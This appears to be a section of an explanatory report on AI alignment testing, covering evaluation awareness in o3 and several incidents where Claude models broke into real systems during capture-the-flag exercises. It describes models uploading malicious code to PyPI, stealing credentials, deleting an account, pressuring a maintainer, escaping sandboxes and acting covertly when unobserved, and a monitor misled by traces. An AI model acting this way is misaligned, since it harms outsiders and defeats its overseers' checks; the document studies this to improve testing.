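Even with clean models, some of a dataset's success on the test is luck, because researchers try many datasets and keep the ones that do best. Suppose ten datasets all leave a true misalignment rate of 5%, and the researchers measure each with 100 runs. There is about a 70% chance that at least one will show a rate of 2% or less. Kutasov and colleagues describe trying many variants of a dataset as one of the most important parts of their work. Luck can't explain a fall from 22% to 1%, but they treat the difference between 1% and 2% as within the margin of error.

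The test is also close to saturation, the point at which good methods all get nearly perfect scores and the test can't rank them. If a model takes no harmful action in $n$ runs, the highest rate $p$ that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that never fails in 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of 0.3%. More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but only for the scenarios in the test. Kutasov and colleagues don't regard Claude Opus 4.5's rate of zero as a guarantee of safety in other situations.

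### Models that notice the test

In one of Apollo Research's tests, OpenAI's o3 had to grade a transcript of itself deliberately underperforming, after reading that an honest grade would stop its release. It sometimes graded honestly only because it had correctly worked out that its alignment was being tested. A developer who saw only the grade would have taken it as evidence that the model was honest.

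Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and usually measure it by counting the reasoning traces that mention a test. Anti-scheming training raised the share of such traces from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini, while the rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether awareness affected behaviour by adding remarks about being in a test to o3's traces, or removing them. The model acted covertly less often when the trace contained such remarks.

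This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the trace themselves. Without the edits, one could argue that aware runs looked better only because easy scenarios are also easy to recognise. But the edits change only what the model has written. Deleting "this is probably a test" doesn't remove whatever in the prompt led the model to write it, and the model may still respond to those clues. An added remark may not just inform the model but also remind it that someone will judge the answer. The experiment also doesn't show how often models recognise a test without mentioning it.

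Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this unspoken recognition. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, and suppose that it never acts covertly in those runs and does so at a rate $u$ in the others. The overall rate is then

$$c = (1-a)\,u$$

Before the training, o3's $c$ was 13% and its spoken awareness was 2.3%, so $u$ was 13.3%. If the training had only raised spoken awareness to 4.5%, the covert rate would have fallen only to 12.7%. For it to fall to the measured 0.4%, o3 would have had to recognise the test in 97% of runs and almost never mention it. That seems unlikely, because o3 often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly. Most of the improvement was therefore probably real, at least in settings like those tested.

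The same reasoning is less reassuring for later models. In an OpenAI training run that used RL only to improve capabilities, spoken awareness rose from 2.0% to 20.6%, so it can grow quickly without any safety training. By late 2026 it was limiting what testers could measure. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, replayed an attack by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with several models. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but they think this may be partly because it mentioned the possibility of an alignment test more often in its traces.

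### Attacks on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

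In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered. It registered the name on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from, and uploaded malicious code. Fifteen outside machines, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new uploads, installed the package. One machine leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the live database of the company that owned the machine.

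Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its trace that the internet was simulated. Anthropic at first took this as the model's belief, but later said it should have been more careful. When researchers showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the attack, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1% of its steps. Tools that translate the model's internal activity into words sometimes produced "this is real" while the trace called the environment simulated, but these tools can produce false output, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

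The other models made different mistakes:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name nearly matched that of the fictional target. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into a stranger's system. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
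- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task. The command to do so didn't work, and it went on to break into an outsider's machine.

In UK AISI's July 2026 incident, the testers had allowed internet access deliberately, not through a configuration mistake, and Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute discovered the problem after its security team detected unusual data transfers out of its research systems. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

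### Replaying the incidents

Both organisations restarted the models from points partway through the incidents, changed what they had read, and simulated everything that followed. These were some of the results:

| Model | Change to the replay | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, PyPI | Signs that the internet is real | Said it might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but left the exercise in about 45% either way |
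| Mythos 5, PyPI | A line stating outright that the site is live and public | Never uploaded by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |
| Mythos 5, PyPI | A reminder of the permitted targets just before it acts | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5, PyPI | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is real | Acted against it in 67%, compared with 69% |
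| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding unauthorised access | Acted against it in 23%, nearly always only reading |
| Mythos 5, UK AISI | 16 additions suggesting or stating that the maintainer is a real outsider | Attacked every time |
| Mythos 5, UK AISI | The same, with a section saying "do not attack" | Attacked in 3 of 25 |

Opus 4.7 behaved as if it had a rule against unauthorised attacks but rarely checked whether the rule applied. Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse because strong evidence changed what it said about its situation but not what it did. Only an explicit correction usually stopped it.

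Järviniemi and colleagues also paused the replays and asked the models directly about the attack. After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in the comparison often did the same. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

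This resembles the behaviour of the models that refuse in writing but make the forbidden tool call anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they would need details of the training to check this. After hundreds of steps, an agent's context consists largely of its own earlier actions, and the fading reminder suggests that a plan already under way influences the agent more than an instruction from a few turns before. Training on single chat exchanges gives a model no practice in abandoning such a plan.

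The replays can exaggerate the problem because they begin with a context already full of bad behaviour. Like any simulation, they also have the weakness that a model can correctly say the situation is simulated.

### How newer models behaved

Anthropic then built fresh simulations in which the honest way to finish the task was to admit that it couldn't be done. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise lay outside the permitted targets. In another, the model could complete its work only by getting out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. These are the shares of runs with a severely harmful action and with an attempted escape:

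| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But both models took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so only the figures for escapes show steady progress. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact order, because the results depend on how it set up the model that ran the simulations. That model also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than fixed scenarios would give. A September 2026 entry in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

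In every capture-the-flag run where a Claude model did severe harm, it had written that something about the situation was fake. Awareness seems to have made behaviour worse in these runs, whereas in the anti-scheming study recognising a test made o3 behave better. The difference may be that a model that suspects its conduct is being tested has a reason to be careful, while one that thinks only that the targets are imaginary may see no harm in attacking them. A single figure for awareness that combines these two beliefs would be hard to interpret.

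Mythos 5 described even the real internet as a simulation, so such a description does not show that a model knew it was in one. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the trace includes a claim that the setting is simulated.

### What the incidents say about teaching principles

Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 presumably had the principle-based training that Anthropic adopted with Opus 4.5, although Anthropic's assessment of the incidents doesn't discuss that training. If so, it didn't reliably carry over to long technical tasks. Anyone who has absorbed the reasons against harming people should hesitate to upload malicious code to a public site. Mythos 5 could often give the right answer when asked.

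We can't conclude from the incidents that teaching principles is useless, because there was no version of these models without that training to compare them with. The incidents also involved a different temptation from the blackmail scenario, since Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models were pursuing any goal beyond finishing the assigned task or trying to evade oversight. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods were no replacement for good RL, and Anthropic suspects that RL environments that reward cheating are the main reason some models escape sandboxes more than others.

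It is unclear how common such conduct is. Anthropic found three of its incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, but in most of those transcripts the model may have had no reason to leave the exercise. UK AISI's figure of nine in 43 is closer to a rate for tasks of this kind with open access, but it comes from one model and a small sample.

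Mythos 5's history suggests that it lacked training in respecting boundaries. Anthropic had some early RL environments that taught this, for instance by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepted failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. Staff found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic released it, but Anthropic now calls leaving the environments out a mistake. It later took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's RL and trained it with a wider set of such environments. On a test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 with 10 the worst, the checkpoint averaged 5.2 before this training and 2.8 after it, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

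Mythos 5's lack of practice in giving up looks like a repeat of the gap in Claude 4's training, which lacked practice with tools. Neither model made up for the missing practice well by itself, even though Mythos 5 had probably learnt far more than Claude 4 about the principles involved.

The tests made this mistake easy to make. When Anthropic chose between the two versions, the second did slightly worse on its alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs.

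### What a better test needs

Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has now added such exercises to its standard checks and plans runs of thousands of turns. These tests will help catch a repeat of the same problem, but they will stop being unfamiliar as soon as developers train against them. A test of generalisation needs scenarios that the people choosing the training data haven't seen, preferably written by someone else and replaced after use.

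A separate audit, like the one on which training with Anthropic's 10,000 transcripts brought no improvement, can show whether progress extends beyond the scenarios that guided the training. It loses this value if researchers check it after every experiment, so they should run it only on the few models they have already chosen.

The stakes also have to look real to the model, even though testers can't let it harm real people. One approach is to imitate actual work closely. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI built simulations whose transcripts the tested models couldn't reliably tell apart from records of real use. Checking whether a model can tell them apart is useful before trusting a low misalignment rate, but testers would have to repeat the check for each new model.

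They should also report conduct separately for runs in which the model mentions a test and runs in which it doesn't. This requires many runs. If a model mentions the test in 90% of 1,000 runs, only 100 remain, and finding no harmful actions in those 100 would still be consistent with a true rate of 3%. Those 100 may also be unusual, for example because the temptation was so subtle that the model missed it. Editing the traces, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did, and examining the model's internal activity for signs that it recognised the test without saying so would help check the result.

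A perfect score on a test is better evidence of safe behaviour if a model known to behave badly fails the same test. Anthropic tested whether models would attack the AI company Hugging Face in a simulation. None of its production models did, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. So the test can detect at least one kind of misalignment. But Mythos 5 also got a perfect score, despite having attacked real systems elsewhere.

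The judge also needs testing. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the reasoning trace led it to believe that nothing was real. When the researchers hid the trace and showed the monitor only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about half of the actions.
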